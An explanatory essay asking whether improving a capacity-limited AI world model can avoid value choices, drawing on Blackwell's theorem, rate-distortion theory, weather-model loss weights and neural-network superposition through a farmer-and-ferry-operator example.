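# Can an AI's World Model Be Improved Without Choosing Values When Its Capacity Is Limited?

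## The question, and three things "value-neutral" can mean

A world model is whatever in a system lets it predict observations, outcomes or the effects of actions. A weather program that uses this morning's air pressure to predict tomorrow's rainfall has one, and so does a chess program that works out the board after each candidate move. Improving a world model makes its predictions more accurate, and people can use those predictions for many purposes. But every world model has a limit on how much it can store and compute, so its builders cannot make it accurate about everything and have to reduce some errors before others. Does that choice always favour some purposes or values over others, or can an improvement be free of any such preference?

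The answer matters for some proposals to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes one from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a "Scientist AI" that forms theories about the world from evidence but does not act on it. It would serve as a guardrail by estimating the effects of actions that other AI systems recommend. If its builders had to choose which effects it predicts well, it could miss other kinds of harm.

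### Four terms

Researchers use "world model" loosely. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, describes the core of the idea as a function that takes the current state of an environment and an action, and returns the next state. It adds that a computer-vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its video frames look, while a researcher in reinforcement learning (where systems learn by trial and reward) asks whether an agent performs better with it. Another survey, *World Models* (2026), finds no definition that the whole field accepts, and would separate models that predict the consequences of actions from generators of realistic sensory data. The broad definition above covers both kinds, since both can run out of capacity.

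Capacity is the limit on how much a model can store or compute. It can be measured in bits, dimensions (how many numbers the model uses to summarise its input) or parameters (the adjustable values that training sets). *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared five machine-learning weather models whose usual versions range from 36.7 million parameters (GraphCast) to 1.3 billion (Aurora).

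A loss function turns each prediction error into a number that training reduces. Under squared error, a forecast that misses by two degrees adds a loss of 4, and one that misses by three degrees adds a loss of 9. A model that predicts many quantities also needs a weight for each of them. *GraphCast* (2022) lists a weight of 1 for air temperature two metres above the ground, and 0.1 each for rainfall, sea-level pressure and the two components of surface wind. After rescaling, an error in rainfall adds a tenth as much to the loss as an equal error in temperature. The developers tuned these weights until accuracy was roughly comparable across the variables. *GraphCast-Mamba* (October 2026) uses the same weights.

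A data mixture is the proportions in which different sources make up the training data. For example, a forecaster might learn from records that come 70% from hill stations and 30% from river stations. In the extreme case, all the data comes from one source. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* discusses a digit reader from 1989 that was trained on zip codes from mail passing through the Buffalo, New York, post office. The developers reported that it sometimes failed on handwriting styles missing from the training set.

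### The farmer and the ferry operator

In a hypothetical valley, a farmer and a ferry operator depend on the same forecasting model. The farmer needs to know about rain in the hills before cutting hay, and the ferry operator needs to know about wind on the river before taking passengers across. The model has limited capacity and can track only rain or wind, not both. For the other, it can only issue the season's long-run average every day. Rain and wind vary independently in this valley, so a good rain forecast gives no clue about the wind.

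If the builders use the model's limited capacity to track rain, the farmer can plan well but the ferry operator has to guess. If they use it to track wind instead, the reverse is true. The instruction "make the model more accurate" doesn't help the builders, because they haven't decided what it should be more accurate about.

Real forecasting models have far more capacity than this, and their builders rarely face so stark a choice, but milder versions do come up. AICON, the German weather service's global machine-learning model, has been in full operational use since March 2026. Many teams train such models over long stretches of forecast time, which raises their headline scores. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026) report in *AICON* that they tried this with 24-hour stretches, found that it worked against fine local detail, and chose to keep the detail. That trade-off comes from the training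 method as much as from the model's size, so it is related to the valley's problem but not a pure case of it.

### The argument that no improvement is neutral

The case for saying that values always enter has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A finite model cannot represent everything well.
2. So improving it means choosing which errors to reduce.
3. Different choices serve different purposes.
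4. Therefore no improvement is value-neutral.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg has made a closely related argument about climate models, which Parker sets out step by step and then criticises in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*. Premise (1) is hard to deny for climate models. As Parker puts it, a simulation has to finish running before the climate changes, so modellers simplify even processes that they understand well. They also work harder on surface temperature and drought than on the average height of some pressure surface far above the ground, because people care more about droughts.

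In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) turn premise (2) into advice. They argue that an agent with limited capacity should use it to predict what its planning will need, not every change in its surroundings. Builders who would rather not choose what to prioritize still end up doing so. In *Building Machine Learning Limited Area Models* (2025), a work on regional weather forecasting, the developers set weights in the loss by hand. They gave temperature near the ground a weight of 1, and temperature at each of eight levels above it a weight of one eighth. Weighting all nine readings equally would have been just as easy, but the upper air would then have counted eight times as much as the ground.

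Winsberg and Harvard's *Scientific Models and Decision-Making* illustrates premise (3) with a subway map. The map shows where to change trains but not how far apart the stations are, so it suits a passenger but would mislead someone on foot. Their main example is the Imperial College London model that informed British policy early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The model had almost 900 parameters and projected infections, hospital admissions, intensive-care demand and deaths. It did not represent people's income or occupation, so nobody could use it to examine whether closing non-essential businesses would shift the disease onto the workers who still had to go in.

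Which weather model is best also depends on the user. When Yu and colleagues compared their five models, Aurora had the lowest error for surface wind and GraphCast had the lowest for temperature near the ground. A ferry operator should therefore pick Aurora, and a fruit grower worried about frost should pick GraphCast. Yu and colleagues conclude that the overall weighted loss is only a rough guide to how good a model is. This gives (3) only limited support, because the comparison is between different designs and does not show that a single model gave up accuracy on temperature to gain it on wind.

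### Why the conclusion does not yet follow

Under premise (2), builders choose which errors to reduce, but the remaining errors need not grow. For example, if the valley's model tracks rain and an engineer finds that the rain gauge reads ten per cent low, correcting the reading takes up no extra room in the model. The correction helps the farmer without affecting the ferry operator. The model could also serve both people if rain and wind did not vary independently. If the same storm fronts brought both, it could use its single slot to track the fronts.

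In *TaiJi*, Wang, Li and Wang (2026) give a large-scale example of an improvement with few visible losers. They trained a small network to blend five existing weather forecasts, varying the blend with place, lead time and the state of the atmosphere. On 2020 weather, the blend had the lowest error for all eight variables they examined, at essentially every lead time from 12 hours to 10 days. They also prove a "no-harm" property: the best possible blend of this kind has an expected error no greater than that of any forecast in it, at the same place and lead time.

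A defender of the argument has two fair replies. First, the blend needs five forecasting systems and a network on top, so it improved partly by using more capacity, and premise (1) is about what happens when capacity is fixed. Second, eight variables don't cover every purpose. A hill farmer, for example, would care about very heavy rain, and the blend predicted too few episodes of it until Wang and colleagues retrained it with a different loss. Even so, the step from (3) to (4) needs the further claim that a limited model can't improve in one place without losing accuracy in another. That may be true of some models but not others.

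The conclusion's second weakness is that "value-neutral" can mean at least three things, and an improvement can be neutral in one sense but not in the others.

### Three meanings of neutrality

A change to a world model is *neutral across purposes* if every possible user, whatever their goal, can do at least as well with the new model's predictions as with the old one's, provided they make the best use of each. Statisticians have an exact test for this. The definition counts only what users can do with the predictions, so it ignores the losses of a hay merchant who profited from the farmer's bad guesses. The gains need not be equal. Recalibrating the rain gauge is neutral even though only the farmer benefits, but moving the model's only slot from rain to wind is not, because it leaves anyone who needs to predict rain worse off.

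A design choice is *neutral in justification* if its makers can defend it on grounds of truth and evidence alone, whatever their motives were. This distinction between justification and motive comes from the philosophy of science. Ward's *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?* separates four senses of "value-laden": values may justify a choice, motivate it, causally influence it, or be goods that the choice affects. Ward's example of the last is a team of meteorologists whose storm-surge model guides evacuation orders. Their modelling decisions affect whether people live, even if everyone on the team was thinking only of accuracy.

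A choice can be neutral across purposes and still fail this test. Suppose the rain gauge reads low, the average wind figure for the river is out of date, and the engineer has time to fix only one. Either repair would leave everyone at least as well off as before. She fixes the gauge because a ruined harvest would hurt the valley more than a few cancelled crossings. That is a sensible reason, but it is not evidence about the weather. Reasons that aren't moral can fail the test too. Parker points out that climate modellers may add one process before another because they already have the code for it. That choice fails because it rests on convenience rather than evidence.

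The reverse can happen too. Suppose the valley council has already set the task of minimizing the total squared error for rain and wind, each measured against its usual variation. Past records show that tracking wind would remove 80% of the wind error, while tracking rain would remove only 50% of the rain error. Given the task, the evidence alone is enough to choose wind, and the farmer loses. Whether the choice is fully value-neutral in this sense depends on how one regards the council's decision to count the two errors equally. Sterkenburg treats the choice of loss function as part of stating the problem, which comes before learning, but accepts that the two are hard to separate in real systems. Some builders give openly practical reasons for their choice of loss function. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) gives more weight to the lower atmosphere because it matters more for weather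 at the surface, where people live. Parker and Winsberg argue in *Values and evidence* that priorities set during model development can affect the conclusions scientists later draw with the model, often in ways they cannot feasibly correct.

A change in what a system knows is *neutral toward the system's goals* if it leaves what the system pursues unchanged. A bare forecaster pursues nothing, so it passes this test trivially, but the test matters for systems that act. Suppose the ferry operator installs a scheduling program whose goal is to run as many safe crossings as it can. If the model's slot moves from rain to wind, the program makes better decisions in pursuit of the same goal. The change is neutral toward the program's goals but not across purposes, because the farmer is worse off.

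Suppose instead that the old model reported a single "bad weather" score, a blend of rain and wind, and the program was instructed to avoid sailing when the score was high. A larger replacement reports rain and wind separately. Anyone who liked the old score can compute it from the two new figures, so no user is worse off. But the program's instructions refer to a score the new model doesn't report, and a hurried engineer connects them to rain. The program now cancels crossings on calm wet days and sails in dry gales. The new model was neutral across purposes, but what the program pursues still changed. Whether that is a passing engineering fault or something deeper bears on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

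The exact test of "better for every purpose" bears on the step from (3) to (4). Compression, loss functions, prediction targets and data mixtures show how far premise (2) holds in practice. Predictors built to serve many users at once challenge premise (3), as does evidence that good world models may converge whatever their goal. The dispute over whether design choices are scientific or moral concerns neutrality in justification. Two other disputes concern neutrality toward the system's goals: whether knowledge can grow without changing those goals, and whether capability and alignment (how well a system's aims match what people want) can vary independently.

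## When one world model is better for every purpose

The exact test for neutrality across purposes comes from *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), in which the statistician David Blackwell asked when one experiment is at least as useful as another to anyone who might act on the result. An experiment in this sense is any source of information, described only by how likely it is to give each report in each possible state of the world. A world model fits this description, with its forecasts as the reports. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) still calls Blackwell's ranking the canonical way to compare how useful sources are to decision-makers.

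Blackwell's theorem is that one source is at least as good as another for every decision-maker exactly when someone could produce the second source's reports from the first's by adding noise or discarding detail. Economists call this *garbling*. The person doing the garbling may look at the first source's report and may toss coins, but may not look at the world. In symbols, let *p*(*x* | *s*) be the probability that the first source reports *x* in state *s*, and *q*(*y* | *s*) the probability that the second reports *y*. The second is a garbling of the first when a single rule *g* satisfies

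*q*(*y* | *s*) = Σ *g*(*y* | *x*) × *p*(*x* | *s*), summing over every report *x*,

for all *y* and *s*. The rule gives the chance of turning *x* into *y*, and it has to be the same rule in every state.

A world model can be at least as good for every purpose without helping everyone. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a test that is right three times in four. Two independent readings are at least as good as one, because anyone can ignore the second. But a second reading doesn't help a person betting on one of two equally likely outcomes. If the readings agree, she bets as she would have anyway, and if they disagree, they cancel out and leave the odds even. The second reading does help someone who acts only when at least 80% sure, because one reading gives 75% confidence and two matching readings give 90%.

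### Three models of the valley's weather

Suppose the farmer and the ferry operator's valley has four equally likely kinds of day. Model A reports only whether it rains, model B reports only whether it is windy, and model C always reports whether it rains but reports whether it is windy only on rainy days.

| Kind of day | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and wind | "rain" | "wind" | "rain, wind" |
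| Rain, no wind | "rain" | "calm" | "rain, calm" |
| Wind, no rain | "dry" | "wind" | "dry" |
| Neither | "dry" | "calm" | "dry" |

A bit is the information in the answer to one fifty-fifty question, so A and B each carry 1 bit. C contains the answer to one such question on dry days and to two on rainy days, so it carries 1.5 bits on average.

Anyone who has C's reports can recover A's by deleting whatever follows the comma. A is therefore a garbling of C, and replacing A with C leaves nobody worse off, whatever they want. The farmer's accuracy on rain stays at 100%. The ferry operator, who could only guess about wind under A, is now right about it on every rainy day and half the dry ones, which raises accuracy from 50% to 75%.

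Replacing B with C also adds half a bit, but the ferry operator's accuracy on wind falls from 100% to 75%. No rule could turn C's reports into B's, because C reports "dry" on both windy and calm days. Nor could any rule turn B's reports into C's, because B's reports contain no information about rain. The farmer should prefer C and the ferry operator should prefer B, so neither model is better for every purpose.

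### Why the theorem holds

One direction is easy to prove. If A is a garbling of C, a user who has C can apply the garbling rule herself and act on the result as she would on A's report. In every kind of weather, she then takes each action as often as she would with A, so she does equally well whatever her goal is. If C allows her a better plan, she can use that instead.

The other direction is harder to prove. Blackwell (1951) proved it only for two possible states and left the general case open. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) credits Sherman and Stein with proving it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and extends the result beyond that case.

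The lecture notes give a short modern proof. Suppose the second source is *not* a garbling of the first. Each strategy for using the first source has a table showing how often it leads to each action in each state. These tables form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two tables is also in the set, because a user can toss a coin to choose between two strategies. Now suppose the available actions are announcements of the second source's possible reports. A user of the second source can simply repeat its report. No user of the first source can match the resulting table, because a strategy that did so would be a garbling rule. The table therefore lies outside the convex set, so a flat plane can separate it from the set. The plane's coefficients assign a number to each action in each state. A user with these numbers as payoffs does strictly better with the second source. With B and C, the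 ferry operator is such a user.

Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, reaches the same result through a game. One player chooses how to act on the second source's reports, and the other chooses how to garble the first source. The game has an equilibrium, which gives the second player a single garbling that works against every plan the first player could adopt.

Börgers also gives an equivalent condition in terms of beliefs. A source that is better for everyone always spreads beliefs out around the same averages. For example, after A reports "rain", the chance of wind is 50%. C splits those rainy days into some where the chance is 100% and others where it is 0%, which still average 50%.

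### More bits and more usefulness

Beliefs that spread out in this way leave less uncertainty on average, so a source that is better for everyone carries at least as many bits. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains that the reverse fails, because a source can carry many bits that a given user doesn't need. In one of its examples, a user earns 3/8 on average with the source that carries about twice as many bits, and 1/2 with the other. Much of the extra information helps to identify a state in which no action earns anything. The paper also cites an older result that one source can carry at least as many bits as another, however often each state occurs, and still be worse for some user.

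If a change to a model helps at least one user and hurts none, the new reports must carry more bits about the world than the old ones, provided every state of the world has some chance of occurring. So if capacity is a cap on those bits, and the model has already reached the cap, no change can help one user without hurting another. The argument that no improvement is neutral therefore succeeds for such a model.

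It fails when the model has unused capacity. Suppose the valley's model has a one-bit slot for rain, and its rain forecasts are right three days in four. The forecasts then carry only about 0.19 bits of information about the rain. An engineer can make them fully reliable without enlarging the slot, so no user of the model is worse off. How much capacity a real model leaves unused depends on how training allocates it.

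### Why most pairs have no ranking

The lecture notes describe "better for every purpose" as a strong condition that most pairs of sources won't satisfy. A case adapted from the end of Blackwell's 1951 paper shows that a small change can break a ranking. Suppose dry days, drizzle and downpours are equally likely. A good sensor never goes off on dry days, but does on half of drizzly days and every day with a downpour. A cheap sensor goes off on 25% of dry days, 50% of drizzly days and 75% of days with a downpour. Flipping the good sensor's result at random one time in four gives the same rates, so the cheap sensor is a garbling of the good one, and the good sensor is at least as useful to everyone.

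Now suppose the cheap sensor goes off on 51% of drizzly days instead. Any garbling of the good sensor must go off in drizzle at a rate exactly halfway between its rates on dry days and in downpours, so the cheap sensor is no longer a garbling of the good one, and neither is better for everyone. By the theorem, somebody must now prefer the cheap sensor. One example is a gardener who gains 2 by planting seedlings in drizzle and loses 1 by planting on any other day. The good sensor is worthless to her, because her expected gain from planting is zero whether or not it goes off. If she plants whenever the cheap one goes off, she gains about 0.007 a day on average. Nobody would choose a sensor for so little, but the criterion counts any loss, however small. In practice it would make sense to tolerate very small losses and to ask how close one model comes to being better for everyone.

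An average benchmark score ranks every pair of world models, including pairs that Blackwell's criterion leaves unranked. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) reports that the economists Radner and Stiglitz objected to any single-number measure of information because it ranks all sources in this way. The order then depends on the weights. If accuracy on rain and accuracy on wind count equally, C scores 87.5% and A and B score 75% each. If wind gets more than two thirds of the weight, B overtakes C. Whoever sets the weights decides how much the farmer's and the ferry operator's purposes count. C scores at least as high as A under every weighting, as the theorem requires.

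Doing at least as well on every benchmark isn't enough either, unless the benchmarks cover every purpose. Suppose a model D reports only whether the day will bring exactly one of rain and wind. D does no better than guessing on rain or on wind, so A beats it on rain and ties on wind. But anyone who needs to know whether exactly one of the two will occur should choose D. Omnipredictors, single predictors built to serve many users, aim only to do well on a stated family of losses.

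### Users who misread or skip the reports

Blackwell's theorem assumes that users know how each source behaves and make the best use of it. By that standard, a rain gauge that reads ten per cent low is as good as an accurate one, because anyone who knows about the fault can correct for it. Repairing the gauge would help only a farmer who didn't know about the fault.

People can also give a report too much or too little weight. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives numbers that fit the ferry operator. Suppose an extra crossing earns 20 on a calm day and loses 30 on a windy one, and the two are equally likely. The operator should sail only if the chance of calm is above 60%. After a vague report that raises the chance to 56%, the operator should still stay in port. An operator who overreacts and reads it as 62.5% will sail and lose about 1.7 a day on average. With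 no forecast, the operator would have stayed in port and lost nothing.

Underreacting causes a different problem. An operator whose beliefs move only half as far as they should can earn less with a more detailed source. Suppose one source separates days that are certain to be windy from days with a 75% chance of calm. The operator still sails on the right days and earns 5 a day on average. A more detailed source splits the 75% days into some with a 62.5% chance of calm and others with 87.5%. The operator now sails only on the 87.5% days and earns about 4.6. Whitmeyer proves that, among rules that distort correct beliefs in the same way whatever the source, only Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities) ensures that a more informative source never hurts and always has some use.

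The theorem assumes that users make the best use of the model they have, and neither operator does. A new model that favors no purpose over another can therefore still hurt real users until they learn how to read it.

The case is less clear when a user can't process extra detail. If ignoring the detail takes no effort, the theorem still applies. For example, a farmer who finds C's second word confusing can stop after the first. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who reads only some of the research that a drug company publishes. Her effort depends on how much she reads, not on how much the company published, so extra papers can't leave her worse off in her own judgment.

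Her decisions may still get worse. In *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), the person supplying the information cares only about how good the user's decision is, while the user also counts the effort of paying attention and may settle for a coarser version of the information. The supplier may then have a reason to withhold detail, to keep the user's attention on what matters most. And if a wind warning sits deep inside a long bulletin, even finding it takes work, so the garbling requires effort that the theorem leaves out.

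### Users with other sources, and users with rivals

Many users consult more than one source. Blackwell showed that a ranking of two sources still holds when the user adds a third that is independent of both, but real sources often overlap. For someone who cares only about rain, Model D alone gives no information, so even a poor rain forecast is better. But if she also has a reliable wind forecast, she can combine it with D's report to work out the rain exactly.

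*Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) gives the stricter condition that covers such users. Each report from the better source must either reveal the state or determine what the other source would have reported. C meets this condition against A because each of C's reports determines A's. So moving from A to C is safe even for people who have other forecasts.

Rivals are a bigger problem, because the theorem assumes that a user's results depend only on her own action and the state of the world. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, describe a card game that breaks this assumption. One player guesses aloud whether a card is red or black, and then the other guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the card's colour, the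 second player does best by naming the colour the first player didn't name, and each wins $3 on average. If only the second player learns the card's colour, the first player's average falls to $1. If both learn it, both name it and get $2 each, so both are worse off than when neither knew.

A player's own knowledge is less likely to harm her. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel show that it can't hurt her in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues that the classic examples of harmful knowledge mistakenly compare two different games. Once both situations are part of one larger game, a player who alone becomes better informed can't end up worse off. What her rivals learn can still harm her, but that harm, like the hay merchant's losses, doesn't count against neutrality across purposes.

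A better forecast also doesn't always benefit a community as a whole. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) imagines identical people who own claims to next year's corn, which will be either plentiful or scarce. If only one person learns which, that person can gain a great deal by trading at the old prices. If everyone learns it at once, prices adjust and everyone ends up with as much corn as they would have had without the forecast, so it is worth nothing to them. The forecast becomes valuable to the community once people can use it to change what they produce, as the farmer does by choosing when to cut hay.

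## How a learner with limited capacity decides what to keep

Blackwell's criterion ranks finished models, but a builder can't use it to decide how to divide a fixed capacity between rain and wind. Rate-distortion theory provides a way to do that, once somebody has decided how bad each error is. The mathematician Claude Shannon founded the theory by asking how few bits a message needs if the receiver can tolerate some mistakes.

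### The fewest bits for a given error

The theory starts from a distortion measure, the rule for how bad each departure from the original is. Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, wrote it as a table with one number for each pair of an original letter and the letter that arrives in its place. For a world model, the original is the actual weather and the copy is the model's report. Given the table and a tolerable average distortion *D*, the rate-distortion function is

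*R*(*D*) is the smallest value of *I*(*X*; *X̂*) among all ways of producing the copy *X̂* from the original *X* with average distortion at most *D*.

Here *I*(*X*; *X̂*) is the number of bits the copy carries about the original. Shannon proved that no code can meet the target with fewer than *R*(*D*) bits per letter, and that codes that encode long runs of letters together can get arbitrarily close to that limit.

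The table that rates how bad each error is comes from outside the theory, and Shannon notes that *R* depends on it as well as on the source. If the table gives a rating of zero to confusing drizzle with a dry day, the best code uses no capacity to tell them apart. If drizzle ruins hay, a farmer would rate that error as worse and get a different code. Somebody also has to choose *D*. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023), which applies the theory to agents with limited capacity, treats *D* as a free parameter that the agent's designer sets.

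### One bit for rain and wind

Suppose the valley's rain varies around its average with a variance of 4, and the wind varies independently with a variance of 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the average, so a model that always forecasts the average has a squared error of 4 for rain and 1 for wind. Suppose also that both quantities follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve. TU Berlin's *Gaussian Rate-Distortion and Reverse Waterfilling* gives the formula for one such quantity with variance σ²:

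*R* = ½ log₂(σ² / *D*), or equivalently *D* = σ² / 4^*R*.

Each bit therefore cuts the squared error to a quarter at best, a limit approached by coding long runs of days together. Coding days together also makes a rate of half a bit a day possible. On a single day, a one-bit report of "above average" or "below average" removes only about 64% of the squared error, compared with 75% at the limit.

The valley's model has one bit a day to divide between rain and wind. The best division depends on how heavily the loss function weights errors about each.

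| Weights, rain : wind | Bits for rain | Bits for wind | Rain error | Wind error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 : 4 | ½ | ½ | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 : 16 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

The weather and the capacity are the same in every row, and only the weights differ. Changing the weights moves the bit from the farmer's quantity to the ferry operator's. The two errors multiply to 1 in each row, so halving one doubles the other, and no row is better than another for both people.

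Equal weights are still a choice, because their effect depends on the units. Recording wind in knots instead of metres per second makes every squared wind error almost four times as large, which is nearly the same as using weights of 1 : 4. Dividing each quantity by its usual variation, a common practice, here has exactly the effect of 1 : 4 weights, because the wind's variance is a quarter of the rain's.

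The conflict is milder when rain and wind are correlated. *On the Gaussian-Quadratic Rate-Distortion Function for Vector Sources with Individual Distortion Constraints* (2026) explains that the best code for correlated quantities first recombines them into independent components, which turns the correlation into differences in variance. Suppose rain and wind each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The component they share has a variance of 1.8, and the remainder has only 0.2. Using the whole bit for the shared component leaves an error of about 0.33 in each quantity. If rain and wind were independent, the best equal split would leave an error of 0.5 in each.

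### Where the next unit of capacity goes

The same reasoning works for any number of items. Let *c*ᵢ be the capacity that item *i* receives, *E*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ) the error that remains, and *w*ᵢ its weight. The goal of training is to make the sum of *w*ᵢ × *E*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ) as small as possible while the capacities add up to a fixed total.

If moving a little capacity from wind to rain would reduce the weighted rain error by more than it raised the weighted wind error, the move would lower the loss, so the current division can't be the best one. At the best division no such move is left, so one more unit of capacity must reduce the weighted error by the same amount for every item that has received some, and by no more than that for any item that has received none.

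For Gaussian quantities, a little extra capacity reduces the weighted error at a rate, per bit, of about 1.39 times the weighted error that remains. The best division of capacity therefore brings weighted errors down to a common level. With weights of 1 for rain and 4 for wind, for instance, a rain error of 2 and a wind error of 0.5 both give a weighted error of 2. Engineers call this *reverse water-filling*, and *An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources* (2022) derives a weighted version. An item whose weighted variance is already below the common level gets no bits, and the model outputs its average.

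An average loss counts an item each time it appears in the data, so the item's weight is its frequency multiplied by the penalty for getting it wrong. If floods threaten on one day in a hundred and all errors carry the same penalty, floods have a hundredth of the weight of something that happens every day, and a small model may ignore them. Penalizing flood errors a hundred times as heavily would make the two weights equal. If the builders set no priorities of their own, the frequencies in the data determine the priorities.

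### When more capacity makes nothing worse

If the valley's model gets a second bit and the weights stay equal, the best division is one and a half bits for rain and half a bit for wind, and both errors fall from 1 to 0.5. The farmer and the ferry operator both gain, without anyone having to choose between them.

This result holds whenever each item's error depends only on its own capacity, each further unit of capacity reduces that error by less than the one before, and the weights stay fixed. Training adds capacity to each item until the next unit would be worth less than a cut-off common to all items, so lowering the cut-off never shrinks any item's share. When total capacity grows, the cut-off can't rise, because every item would then have the same share or less and some of the new capacity would go unused. Each item therefore keeps at least the share it had, and its error doesn't grow.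 *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), which models a consumer as a channel with limited capacity, states that in the Gaussian case the common level falls as capacity rises.

Lower average errors don't by themselves make an improvement neutral across purposes, but in the Gaussian example the second bit also passes Blackwell's test. The ideal report behaves like the true value with random noise added. More bits mean less noise, so the one-bit report is a garbling of the two-bit report.

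Some users may still gain more than others. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) compared 13 model variants on 11 multilingual datasets and found that a model with better overall performance wasn't necessarily fairer across languages. This finding doesn't rule out gains for every language.

The guarantee can fail if tracking something takes a fixed amount of capacity and partial tracking is useless. Suppose that tracking wind takes 2 units of capacity and removes 6 points of weighted loss, while tracking rain takes 3 units and removes 10. A model with 2 units should track wind. With 3 units it should drop wind and track rain, so the ferry operator is worse off with the larger model. The model needs 5 units to track both. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, and it also arises when a model can't hold all the facts from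 its different data sources.

Changing the weights can break the guarantee too. If the builders double the capacity to two bits but also change the weights from 1:1 to 1:16, the errors go from (1, 1) to (2, 0.125). The farmer's forecast gets worse even though the model has twice the capacity. New versions of real systems often combine extra capacity with a new loss function or new data, so when an upgrade leaves a user worse off, the model's size isn't necessarily the cause.

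Further training on new data can have a similar effect without any change in size. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested six families of language models in 101 languages, using pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They compared each base model with its post-trained version, which developers had trained further, typically to follow instructions. Post-training made the models worse at grammar, especially in languages with little available text. Larger models declined less, though unevenly. Writing the prompt in the language being tested recovered part of the lost ability, so some of it was still in the model but hard to reach.

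### Features that share a dimension

The remaining condition is that items don't interfere with each other. Neural networks often don't meet this condition, because they store many things in the same numbers. A *feature* is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", that a layer represents as a direction in space. A layer that uses 100 numbers has 100 dimensions, so at most 100 directions can be at right angles to one another. *Superposition* means storing more features than that by letting their directions overlap.

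In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a small case that fits the valley. Suppose a layer has to record fog, frost and hail with only two numbers. It can assign each a direction in a plane, 120 degrees from the other two. On a day with hail alone, the readout for hail is correct, and the readouts for fog and frost are negative. A standard component called a ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, so all three readouts are then correct. But if all three occur together with equal strength, their directions cancel, and the layer's two numbers are the same as on a day with none of them.

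If such days almost never happen, this arrangement saves a dimension and reduces average accuracy very little. But the model is useless to someone whose plans depend on those days, however well it handles fog, frost and hail separately.

The idea comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and colleagues trained small networks to pass a list of features through a narrow layer and reconstruct it. They varied how rare and how important the features were. As Shi and colleagues recount, the trained networks gave some features their own dimension, made others share dimensions and dropped the rest. The features that shared dimensions often formed regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons.

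Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned these observations into a theory of allocation. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it uses. If *W*ᵢ is the direction for feature *i*, including its length, then

*C*ᵢ = (*W*ᵢ · *W*ᵢ)² / Σ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)², summing over every feature *j*, including *i* itself.

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the fog, frost and hail example, each feature overlaps each of the other two by −½, so its capacity is 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds. The features' capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

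From there, Scherlis and colleagues derive the same rule as for rain and wind. Features share dimensions only when a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount, the cut-off, for each of them. A feature gets a full dimension if capacity beyond that would still reduce the loss by more than the cut-off. The network ignores a feature if even the first small amount of capacity would reduce the loss by less than the cut-off.

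"Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks" solves one toy network exactly. In one version, the network has three neurons for six features, and one feature differs in importance from the other five. Suppose each feature is active one time in five, with its value spread evenly over a range. The network then gives that one feature its own dimension if it is at least about 1.8 times as important as each of the others, and ignores it below about 0.36 times. In between, the feature shares dimensions with others. If features are instead active at least three times in five, sharing never helps, and the network keeps the three most important features and drops the rest.

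The guarantee about extra capacity can still hold with sharing. In this toy network, the value of giving a feature more capacity depends only on that feature's own length and capacity, so widening the layer never shrinks any feature's share. In the networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, however, features form small separate groups, and the capacities within each group must add up to a whole number. Capacity therefore can't move between groups in small amounts, which brings back the problem of lumps.

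### Superposition in larger models

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general account of deep learning theory, presents the toy results as a rule of thumb that important or common features tend to get cleaner directions, while rare ones can be packed together with less loss. Testing this in a large language model is harder, because nobody has a full list of its features.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) avoided the problem by treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature. They began with toy networks whose features varied in frequency. With weak superposition, a network represented only the most frequent features, so its loss came almost entirely from the ones it ignored. With strong superposition, it represented every feature, with the most frequent nearly at right angles to one another and the rarer ones overlapping more.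 The loss then fell roughly in inverse proportion to the layer's width, unless the frequencies were very uneven.

This difference affects who benefits from a larger model. In a network with weak superposition, extra width goes to the next most frequent features, so people who care about very rare ones don't benefit until the network is wide enough to represent them. With strong superposition, extra width reduces overlap among all the features, so most people should gain a little.

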